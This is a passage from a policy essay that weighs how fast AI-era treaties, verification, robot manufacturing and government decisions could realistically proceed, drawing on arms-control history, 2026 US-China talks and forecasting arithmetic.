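Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A little arithmetic suggests why the limit is so small. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them running at half their peak speed do

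16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶

operations a second. They would pass 10²² in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

A government that hid chips could do far more. If a country owned a million H100s and hid 1 percent of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷, would take about three years. So a count that misses 1 percent of the chips can't prevent small violations, but it would greatly delay a very large one.

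That protection lasts only as long as algorithms don't improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, and research that would make cheating easier to hide, such as finding a way to train large models on scattered chips. Research is the hardest of the four to monitor, because a few people working on a better algorithm look like ordinary office workers.

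Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but they warn that AI progress could make it less so. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, which leaves about a year according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast.

### How soon the checks could work

The MIRI draft would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms to take over some of their work. Inspectors can start soon after a government lets them in. Under the INF Treaty, they began checking missile sites a month after the treaty took effect and had 60 days to finish the first round. Mechanisms that require new chips would take longer. A company usually needs two years or more to design a chip and get it into mass production, and the old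 chips would still be running by then.

Both sides must also trust the instruments, which in one case took many years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they couldn't agree on how to measure an explosion. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. For most of that time neither government was in a hurry, and the physics was not especially hard.

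Inspectors must also detect violations quickly. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second scenario, assumes that by default only two months separate AI that outperforms the best human experts from superintelligence. If inspectors make surprise visits to a hidden project at random, on average once every *T* months, the chance that they miss a two-month sprint is *e*^(−2/*T*). This is about 72 percent with a visit every six months on average, and about 14 percent with one every month. The true chance would be higher, because inspectors can only visit places they know about. A treaty made late in a takeoff therefore needs near-constant surveillance, though slower inspections could be enough if it were made several years earlier.

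Countries also fear being inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring needed to show a state is complying may also make it easier to attack. If no level of monitoring reassures one side without endangering the other, they won't agree, even if both would like fewer weapons. This problem is serious for AI because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is running may also be able to steal the software or find out where to aim a missile. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their own proposal.

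### Plan A: freeze first, negotiate later

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, offers a way around part of this problem. It calls its central deal Plan A. In its scenario, the United States has a large lead over China in both AI capability and computing power by 2029, which gives it leverage.

The deal begins with a pause. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models, while data centres keep running existing ones. Verification at this stage can be fairly crude, since it only has to confirm that nobody is training. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which the leading companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The weights stay secret so that a hidden project can't copy them.

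If the algorithms are public, an inspector has far fewer secrets to steal, which makes inspection easier to accept. But companies would lose most of their competitive advantage and, according to the scenario, would probably fight the plan.

Plan A expects any pause to fail eventually, as the START treaties did after about thirty years. So in its story, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its computers rather than lose them to the other. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, concedes that so much building is wise only if hidden projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat of destruction work. If the deal failed and the data centres survived, the race would resume with far more chips than before.

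There is a good precedent for agreeing a freeze first and a full agreement later. In November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed on a short interim deal that froze the most sensitive parts of Iran's nuclear programme, which gave them time to write the full text over the next 20 months. However, Iran already had inspectors at its declared sites, and an unverified freeze is riskier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped nuclear testing late in 1958 while they negotiated, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret.

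Plan A is a poor guide to how quickly rivals are likely to agree a treaty, because its American government behaves about as well as one could hope. It is more useful for showing that rivals could pause within weeks or months and agree a detailed treaty years later, whereas *AI 2027* has no such pause.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing, set up a trade council. In September, a round of trade talks in the United States included the two countries' first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent kept chip export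 controls out of the discussion.

On September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to a channel for incidents. This was a modest start, and Trump had seemed to want nothing more. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him the day before as wanting to leave the matter "exactly where it is". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points of the agreement from the Chinese side.

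The US and China agreed to the dialogue and incident channel extremely fast, five days after it was proposed, because the terms were vague. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

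The hotline between Washington and Moscow went through the same stages in 1963. The two governments signed an agreement on June 20, with an annex that specified the cables, the radio link and the teleprinters, and the line opened 71 days later. The equipment for an AI channel would be easy to set up today, but deciding what to report and making sure that somebody answers would be harder. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and China refused.

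Before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on November 19, after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" on AI, but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

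The most definite result was an agreement between the leaders that a human must always take part in a decision to launch a major military operation, Bessent said (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had said in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so extending the principle to major operations in general took two years. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is hard to see how either could check it, because even a general who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute has, at least formally, taken part in the decision.

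In the 60 days after Bessent's proposal, the two countries agreed on a dialogue, a channel and two principles, which is quicker than sceptics of AI diplomacy would have guessed. None of these agreements limits the training of models or allows inspectors into data centres. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

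### Whether one page would be enough

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a deal on AI between the two countries could be a one-page document. There is some precedent for such a short agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is only a few pages long, and Bush and Gorbachev coordinated nuclear cuts without a shared text. A single page could require each government to report an escaped AI within a day, or to stop public releases of models above some level of ability. That would resemble the hotline bargain in the "Diplomacy" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations.

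A short treaty works when each side can see for itself whether the other is complying. Rivals could see each other's battleships and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and they can see public releases of AI models, but not secret training runs. The parties to the one-page White House accord of September also couldn't see for themselves whether the others were complying.

Distrust could also prevent a deal of any length. A one-page treaty would do nothing to solve Fearon's commitment problem. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals may also reject the inspections meant to replace trust. Even Scher and colleagues, who favour a treaty more strongly than almost anyone, write that the political will for theirs doesn't yet exist.

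Distrust is a weaker objection to a first step than to a full halt. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little in 1963, but they still agreed to the part of a nuclear test ban that didn't require trust. If a serious incident convinced both leaders that they were in danger, they could probably announce a pause in new training within weeks. Each could watch the other's largest known data centres using satellites, electricity data and spies. Inspectors might enter the declared sites a few months later. Counting chips accurately enough to detect a hidden 1 percent would probably take more than a year, and so would developing monitoring devices that both sides trust.

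A pause like that could fit inside a takeoff of nine to thirteen months only if it started early, and it would be fragile until the inspectors arrived. Governments could shorten the wait by testing the instruments together now, as the American and Soviet scientists did in 1988. A trial at one data centre in each country would need no treaty.

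## How far AI could speed up factories and governments

In the historical cases, people did all the work of building tanks, drafting treaties and arguing in court, and they learned much of it as they went. Forecasters who expect AI to compress these timelines argue that the cases are therefore a poor guide to a world with advanced AI, in which a company could run as many copies of a skilled AI engineer or diplomat as its chips allowed. This is a good argument where a shortage of skilled labour caused the delay, but a much weaker one where people were waiting for concrete to set, a part to arrive or an election to take place.

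### A million robots a month

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028 to make robots. The company is worth $10 trillion by then, so it buys them with a small fraction of its shares. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that converting 10 percent of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They project a million robots a month by mid-2028. In the race ending, production reaches that level by the end of 2028.

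Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoid robots per square foot a year, close to the rate of about 0.1 cars per square foot at car factories. At that rate, a tenth of the American car industry would have room to make roughly 90,000 robots a month.

*AI 2027* gives much less support for the next step, from 100,000 to a million robots a month. At the same ratio, a million a month would fill every car factory in the country. That total also includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines, which makes it easier to reach but harder to interpret. If drones and robot vacuum cleaners count, the world already made about four million robots a month in 2025, or about 50 million in the whole year, but only about 16,000 of that year's robots were humanoids.

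Parts limit humanoid robot production more than floor space does. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire current output of the scarcest types, they would have enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 100,000 humanoids a month would take more than twice that output, and making a million a month would take 24 times as much. Denain and Rivière think a large enough surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, because making reducers takes precision but no clean rooms.

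Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, but the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows about five months for the whole programme. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. *AI 2027* has production reaching a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. If most of them are humanoids, it expects within months what would be a very good result after three years.

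Denain and Rivière assume, though, that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion. In *AI 2027*, nearly a million superintelligences run it, and the authors guess that factories would convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War. Their dates depend heavily on that guess. On Denain and Rivière's projection, the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, so a million a month would be a 60-fold increase. Here is how long that would take at several growth rates:

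| Growth in output per year | Time for a 60-fold increase | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (a guess for robots at a wartime pace) | 1.8 years | 4 months |
| 4.65-fold (American synthetic rubber) | 2.7 years | 6 months |
| 2.8-fold (American fighter planes) | 4.0 years | 10 months |
| 1.91-fold (Soviet tanks) | 6.3 years | 15 months |

The tenfold figure comes from a commenter on *How Quickly Could Robots Scale Up?*, and the other figures are Second World War rates that Denain and Rivière collected. The dates in the last column, counted from February 2028, fall between June 2028 and May 2029. The scenario's dates are therefore consistent with its fivefold guess. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an AI on a video call with each worker, explaining which piece to install where, while other copies follow up with every supplier. They call fivefold a reasonable guess but say they are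 very uncertain about it, and nobody has good evidence for it.

### Detroit in 1942

The wartime conversion started with a long argument. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed using idle car machinery to make war goods, according to *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (1942). Car executives were reluctant because sales were good and they feared losing customers to rivals, according to Mazzeno's *American automobile industry in the 1940s* (2021). Some firms took on military work in 1941 but kept making cars.

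Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Four weeks later the government ordered carmakers to stop civilian production from February 1, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car* records that Ford workers finished their last V-8 car on February 10. American factories made no more civilian cars until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*.

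By the middle of 1942, the carmakers were turning out trucks, tanks and aircraft parts. Total American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. The decision came 13 months after Reuther's proposal, the first large deliveries about five months after that, and full output almost two years after the order. The five-month figure understates how long conversion took, because Chrysler had begun making tanks in a new government-built plant in 1941.

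Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, in Michigan, shows what caused the delays. It completed its first B-24 in September 1942 and reached its peak of 428 a month in April 1944, 19 months later. Workers had nowhere to live nearby, and the army kept drafting them. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. Its engineers also had to learn how building bombers differed from building cars. In one example from *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942), a connecting rod for an aircraft engine took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for one in a Cadillac.

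Most of those were problems of skill and staffing, so a superintelligent manager with robot workers could have avoided many of them. At five times the speed, the 19 months at Willow Run would shrink to about four. This is the best historical support for the scenario's guess. AI would have helped less with shortages of raw materials, which also stopped assembly lines in 1942 and 1943. *AI 2027* gives a reasonable explanation for how the 13 months of argument could be avoided, which is that factory owners expect huge profits from robots and so are eager to sell.

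### Chips, power and the grid

Robots need chips to think with, and new factories need electricity. Construction times for these vary enormously:

| Project | Time from start to operation |
|---|---|
| xAI's first data centre in Memphis, 2024 | 4 months |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Kumamoto, Japan, 2022–2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona, 2021–2024 | About 3.5 years |
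| American power plants that opened in 2023, from asking for a grid connection | Typically about 5 years |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was fast partly because it moved into an empty factory and ran portable gas turbines while it waited for the grid. The contrast between the two plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, suggests that experienced workers and simpler permits can save the better part of a year. AI could probably save more. Much of the five-year wait for a grid connection goes on engineering studies, which AI could do in days, but someone still has to make the transformers and string the lines.

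The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. It says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding growth back (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026).

### How fast an automated economy could double

Once robots can make more robots, growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, calls what follows an industrial explosion. Robots and AIs would extract materials, assemble robots, and build factories, power plants and chips. Doubling the number of factories and AIs would double output, and any improvements the AIs found would raise it further, so growth would keep speeding up. But MacAskill and Moorhouse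 expect a fairly gradual start, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

The world economy now doubles about every 20 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a robot economy could double in about a year, and they cite Tesla's Shanghai plant as support. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant itself probably weighs less than a million tons, so it probably makes more than its own weight in cars each year. The comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations that supply the factory, all of which would have to double too.

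*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace every worker, that all other production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that everything the automated industries make is reinvested. Under these assumptions, the automated industries double in size about once a year, which roughly matches the much cruder estimate from the car factory.

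The economy as a whole takes longer, because the automated part starts from almost nothing. A simple version of the model is in Binder's companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Suppose the automated part grows at a rate *g* and investors add a share *s* of today's output to it each year. If *k* is the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output, total output doubles after

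*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) ÷ *g*

With round numbers of *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the doubling takes 4.5 years if investors put in 13 percent of output a year, roughly what the United States now spends on new physical capital. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times as much saves just eight years, so money is not the main obstacle.

In the full model, energy is the slowest of the essential industries to grow. With every machine running around the clock, it doubles in 2.4 years, or about four years once construction time is included. The second doubling takes only about two more years. Breaking up the existing economy for parts saves a few months at most, since most of its capital is either in use or housing. That counts against *AI 2027*, which predicts that the early robot economy will gain a great deal by taking parts from the human one.

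Binder's model assumes the methods of 2017. Superintelligence would surely improve on them, which would make growth faster. But the model also speeds growth up by assuming a perfect planner, full automation from the first day and no regulators. Sceptics expect the early stages alone to take much longer. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker guesses that going from a working prototype to 100 million or more good humanoid robots would take 10 to 20 years. The speaker points out that Waymo's self-driving cars work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them to replace most taxis.

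Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years without stopping it. Even if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, because workers freed from the other 19 could do that one. This argument leaves out the time needed to retrain people, such as accountants who would have to learn to wire substations, but retraining also takes years rather than decades.

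Robot factories would eventually matter a great deal to the balance of power. If their output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. But that advantage would arrive well after a takeoff of nine to thirteen months, during which governments would mostly have the factories, power stations and weapons they started with.

### What AI can and can't hurry in politics

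Much of a government's work is reading, writing and analysis, which AI can already do quickly. Many of the remaining steps take as long as people choose or the law requires:

| Task | What sets the pace | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and translating a treaty | Skilled labour | Cut weeks to hours |
| Finding terms both sides would accept | Skilled labour, and honesty about what each side wants | Help a lot if both sides confide in it |
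| Court hearings | Each side's right to reply, and the judge's calendar | Prepare the case faster |
| Ratification | Votes | Answer legislators' questions |
| Elections | Dates set by law | Nothing about the date |
| Trust between rivals | Kept promises and tested instruments | Design better instruments |

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on whether AI can help parties find terms. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and an AI drafted a statement for each group to endorse, then revised it after criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage for a 2024 system, and the participants, unlike governments, had no reason to hide their real positions.

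Speeding up one stage of a process can save no more time than that stage takes. If AI had made the New START arms talks ten times as fast but had not sped up the Senate vote and other formalities, the whole process would have taken about 11 months instead of 21. Even instant talks would have cut it only to about ten. Leaders can skip some of these steps, as they did with the Iran deal, which never went to the Senate, but doing so requires a political decision.

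*AI 2027* is realistic about the limits on how far AI could speed up governments. By February 2028, the US president in the scenario has an AI adviser that is better than top human experts at almost everything. It runs as 400,000 copies, each thinking 75 times as fast as a person, and has reports ready on the hundred questions he is most likely to ask. It offers a deal with China as one option, but he chooses to race, and the treaty comes five months later. In the race ending, new medicines pass through the US drug regulator at record speed, which the scenario still calls "excruciatingly slow".

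AI might also let rival governments check each other's honesty instead of relying on trust. *AI 2027* suggests reliable lie detectors, which each side could use when asking the other's officials whether they were cheating, but it says politicians would resist them because they want to remain able to lie. A government that suspected its rival's AI of rigging the detectors would also need evidence that it hadn't.

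Faster technology also gives governments more to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with new weapons and other problems whose solutions are hard to reverse. If that took five years, each year would bring 20 years' worth of new problems, and a government that used AI to work ten times as fast would still fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't always leave such problems for later AIs to solve, so they want governments to prepare now.

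### Whether AI could persuade people faster

If legislatures and voters cause much of the delay, an AI that changes minds quickly could shorten it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an OpenAI model. A short conversation reduced their belief by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

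AI can also compete with human persuaders. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person.

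If one conversation with an AI can weaken a firmly held belief, a sudden swing in public opinion is more plausible than it used to be. But people have to agree to the conversation. In a real dispute over a treaty, opponents would have persuasive AIs of their own, and the two sides' efforts might largely cancel out. Convincing a head of state to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre is also much harder than weakening someone's belief in a conspiracy theory or winning a short debate. The results are better evidence that AI could help win a vote than that it could settle a conflict between rivals.

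### How quickly people adopt AI

These gains arrive only when people use the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption in important areas takes decades, mainly because mistakes there can have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as reoffending or making an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more ambitious tool, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases. They note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

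AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while predictions of slow adoption focus on the most cautious ones. Hospitals may be slow to buy an AI system, but 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. People can start using a chatbot without a committee's approval, and many do so against their employer's rules.

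The reply also points out that the scenario in *AI 2027* mainly depends on AI companies, the government and the military adopting AI. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

AI Futures Project has the better argument about offices, because a president needs only one aide with a good AI to get faster advice, even if the rest of the civil service lags years behind. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about physical industry. A robot maker that wants to move fast still needs gears, transformers and permits from firms and officials who may be slow, and the slowest of them can limit how quickly it expands. AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers but doesn't think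 they are insurmountable.

### Test scores and effects in the world

Earlier sceptics mostly doubted the technology itself. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that language models couldn't reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. Less than five months later, in December 2024, the puzzles' organiser, ARC Prize, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 percent.

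A newer objection is that AI has changed the world much less than its test scores would suggest. The consultant who criticised *AI 2040* in July 2026 argued that people shown today's scores 10 or 20 years ago would have expected AI to hold great political power, to have made far-reaching scientific discoveries, or at least to have destroyed a large share of office jobs. By that summer, the consultant argued, none of this had happened. Forecasters who expect a sudden jump in AI's power should therefore explain why the next decade won't bring the same disappointment.

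The consultant offers several possible explanations. AI models may rely on memory more than people do, so they do best on tasks close to their training. A few steps that AI can't do may slow down everything else. Or AIs may find it hard to build on one another's work, as in human fields where clever people have worked for decades without much lasting progress. The consultant guesses that control over AI will matter about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That would still be an extremely rapid change, but much slower than in *AI 2027*.

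Kokotajlo answered that the effects are larger than the critique allows. AI company revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and so has AI's contribution to economic growth. He also counts AI companies' own use of AI as an effect, and probably the most important one, because it speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Binder reports that by August 2026, AI had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. This supports Kokotajlo's view of work done on computers, though Binder had also tried to automate his own job without success.

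The Remote Labor Index is a more direct measure of useful work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional did. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Models at the time already did very well on many written tests, so the gap the consultant describes was real in 2025. AI has since improved too much for that figure to describe late 2026.

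Effects on the economy as a whole are harder to find. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, and in July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, but it also fits *AI 2027*, in which the robot economy doesn't begin until 2028.

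## Whether all the steps could happen together

Many of the steps in a compressed scenario have happened quickly before. Congress has passed an emergency law in two weeks, a government has fallen in 11 days, and rivals have written a treaty in 10 days. But a compressed scenario needs several such steps within about a year of each other, which can be far less likely than any one of them.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

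Under the conjunction rule of probability, the chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). If there is a 30 percent chance of a US-China treaty by 2028, the chance of both that treaty and the fall of the Chinese government by 2030 is at most 30 percent.

People often break this rule, including professional forecasters. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.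 Because each forecaster saw only one version, nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

Tversky and Kahneman think the invasion raised people's estimates because it supplied a cause for the suspension. People find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and their higher answer to the easier question raises their estimate for both. A reader of an AI scenario can make the same mistake. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, every step will seem reasonable, but the whole scenario has only about an 11 percent chance.

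The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argues that much of the persuasive force of *AI 2027* comes from storytelling. He notes, for example, that readers learn of one new AI through a briefing to the president, when they need to know how anyone could build it. He also objects that the scenario gives no probabilities for its steps. As an illustration, he supposes that it requires eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance, which would make the chance of all eight happening about 1 in 26 billion.

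Marcus is right about the storytelling, but his arithmetic is a poor guide to the odds because the steps aren't independent. A government is much more likely to seize AI companies if AI has just automated AI research. If the first step had a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven had a 70 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all eight would be about 1 in 240, or about 100 million times his figure. Marcus also argues that a delay in any step pushes back everything after it, but a late step can catch up, as the speed-up of AI research had done by November 2026.

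### One story among many

Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario should not be judged by the chance that every detail comes true. In poker, the chance of being dealt any particular five cards is 1 in 2,598,960, but the chance of being dealt exactly one pair is about 42 percent. Similarly, the exact events of *AI 2027* could be almost impossible while a fast takeoff with some kind of political crisis is quite likely. A fair test would add up the chances of all the scenarios that count as compressed, including those with a different leading company or no whistleblower.

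This reply is correct but incomplete, because scenario writers choose their stories, whereas a dealer draws cards at random. A single story therefore shows that its author thinks a compressed future is possible, but it is little evidence of how many other futures are compressed too.

Some groups choose their scenarios more systematically. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes how the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its scenarios. The team started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether there is a treaty. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, without estimating how likely each was. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's science office (GO-Science) similarly combines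 six uncertainties into five scenarios, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each.

Scenario sets like these help readers avoid fixating on one story, but without likelihoods, readers can't tell whether a compressed future has a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent one. To estimate that chance, a forecaster has to say how long each step might take and how the steps depend on one another.

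### Five steps of two months each

Suppose that a scenario needs five steps, each with a median length of two months. Suppose also that the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of delays. The length of a step in months is then

2 × *e*^(σ*Z*)

where *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve and σ, which sets how long the tail is, equals 1. Half of all steps take less than two months, one in five takes more than 4.6 months, and about one in 19 takes more than ten.

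Adding the five medians gives ten months. A simulation instead draws a random length for each step, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results depend heavily on how the steps are connected:

| How the steps are connected | Median total | Within six months | Within a year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, with independent delays | 14 months | 4% | 38% | 4% |
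| One after another, with one cause behind every delay | 10 months | 30% | 57% | 10% |
| All at the same time, with independent delays | 6 months | 48% | 83% | 1% |

In the first row, the median total is four months longer than the sum of the medians. This is because a two-month step can finish at most two months early but ten or more months late, and with five steps, there is a good chance that at least one is badly delayed.

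The first row describes a world in which each actor waits for the previous one. The White House acts only once it has proof of a takeoff, diplomats start only once the White House controls the companies, and inspectors start only once there is a treaty. Each step also has its own reasons for delay, such as a lawsuit, a Senate vote or a shortage of gears.

In the second row, the steps still happen one after another, but a single factor determines how quickly they all happen. That factor might be how frightened the leaders are or how much of the work AI can do. When one step is quick, the others are too, so a six-month total is about seven times as likely as in the first row. A total of over three years is also more likely, because the same factor can slow every step.

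In the third row, no one waits for one step to finish before starting another. Diplomats draft a treaty during the takeoff, lawyers prepare emergency orders in advance, and engineers test inspection equipment before it is needed. The total time is then the length of the slowest step. In this example, preparation shortens the total more than a shared cause does.

Two months is optimistic for some of the steps. The New START treaty, for example, took almost 11 months to negotiate. If one of the five steps has a median of 11 months and the rest stay at two, the chance of finishing within six months in the third row falls from 48 to 15 percent, and the median time to finish rises to 13 months. Adding a large robot industry, which takes years to build, would reduce the chance to almost zero.

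The tail may also be longer than the example assumes. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years for the time from automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years, or about five times the median. In the example, the 80th percentile is only 2.3 times the median. A larger σ makes both very short and very long steps more common.

### Why the most likely story is too fast

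The example also shows that the modal, or most likely, story can be much faster than the median one. The most likely length of each step is 2 ÷ *e* months, or about 22 days, so a writer who gave every step its most likely length would finish the story in 3.7 months. If the steps come one after another with independent delays, the chance that they would all finish that quickly is well under 1 percent.

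MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that speaks only for its author, criticizes *AI 2027* for repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. It says this leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of planning a project as if nothing will go wrong. The essay argued in 2025 that the next 30 months would bring wild twists that the most likely story leaves out, such as a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack or drastic regulation. The author placed the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but in about 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

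Newspapers have confused the two measures. In January 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, and they compared the scenario's modal year, 2027, with later dates based on medians. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that his median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of more than two years but smaller than the comparison implied. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its medians very prominently. It also distinguishes the median of many simulated futures from the date a model gives when every setting is at its median. The two can differ a lot, as 14 months and ten months do in the example.

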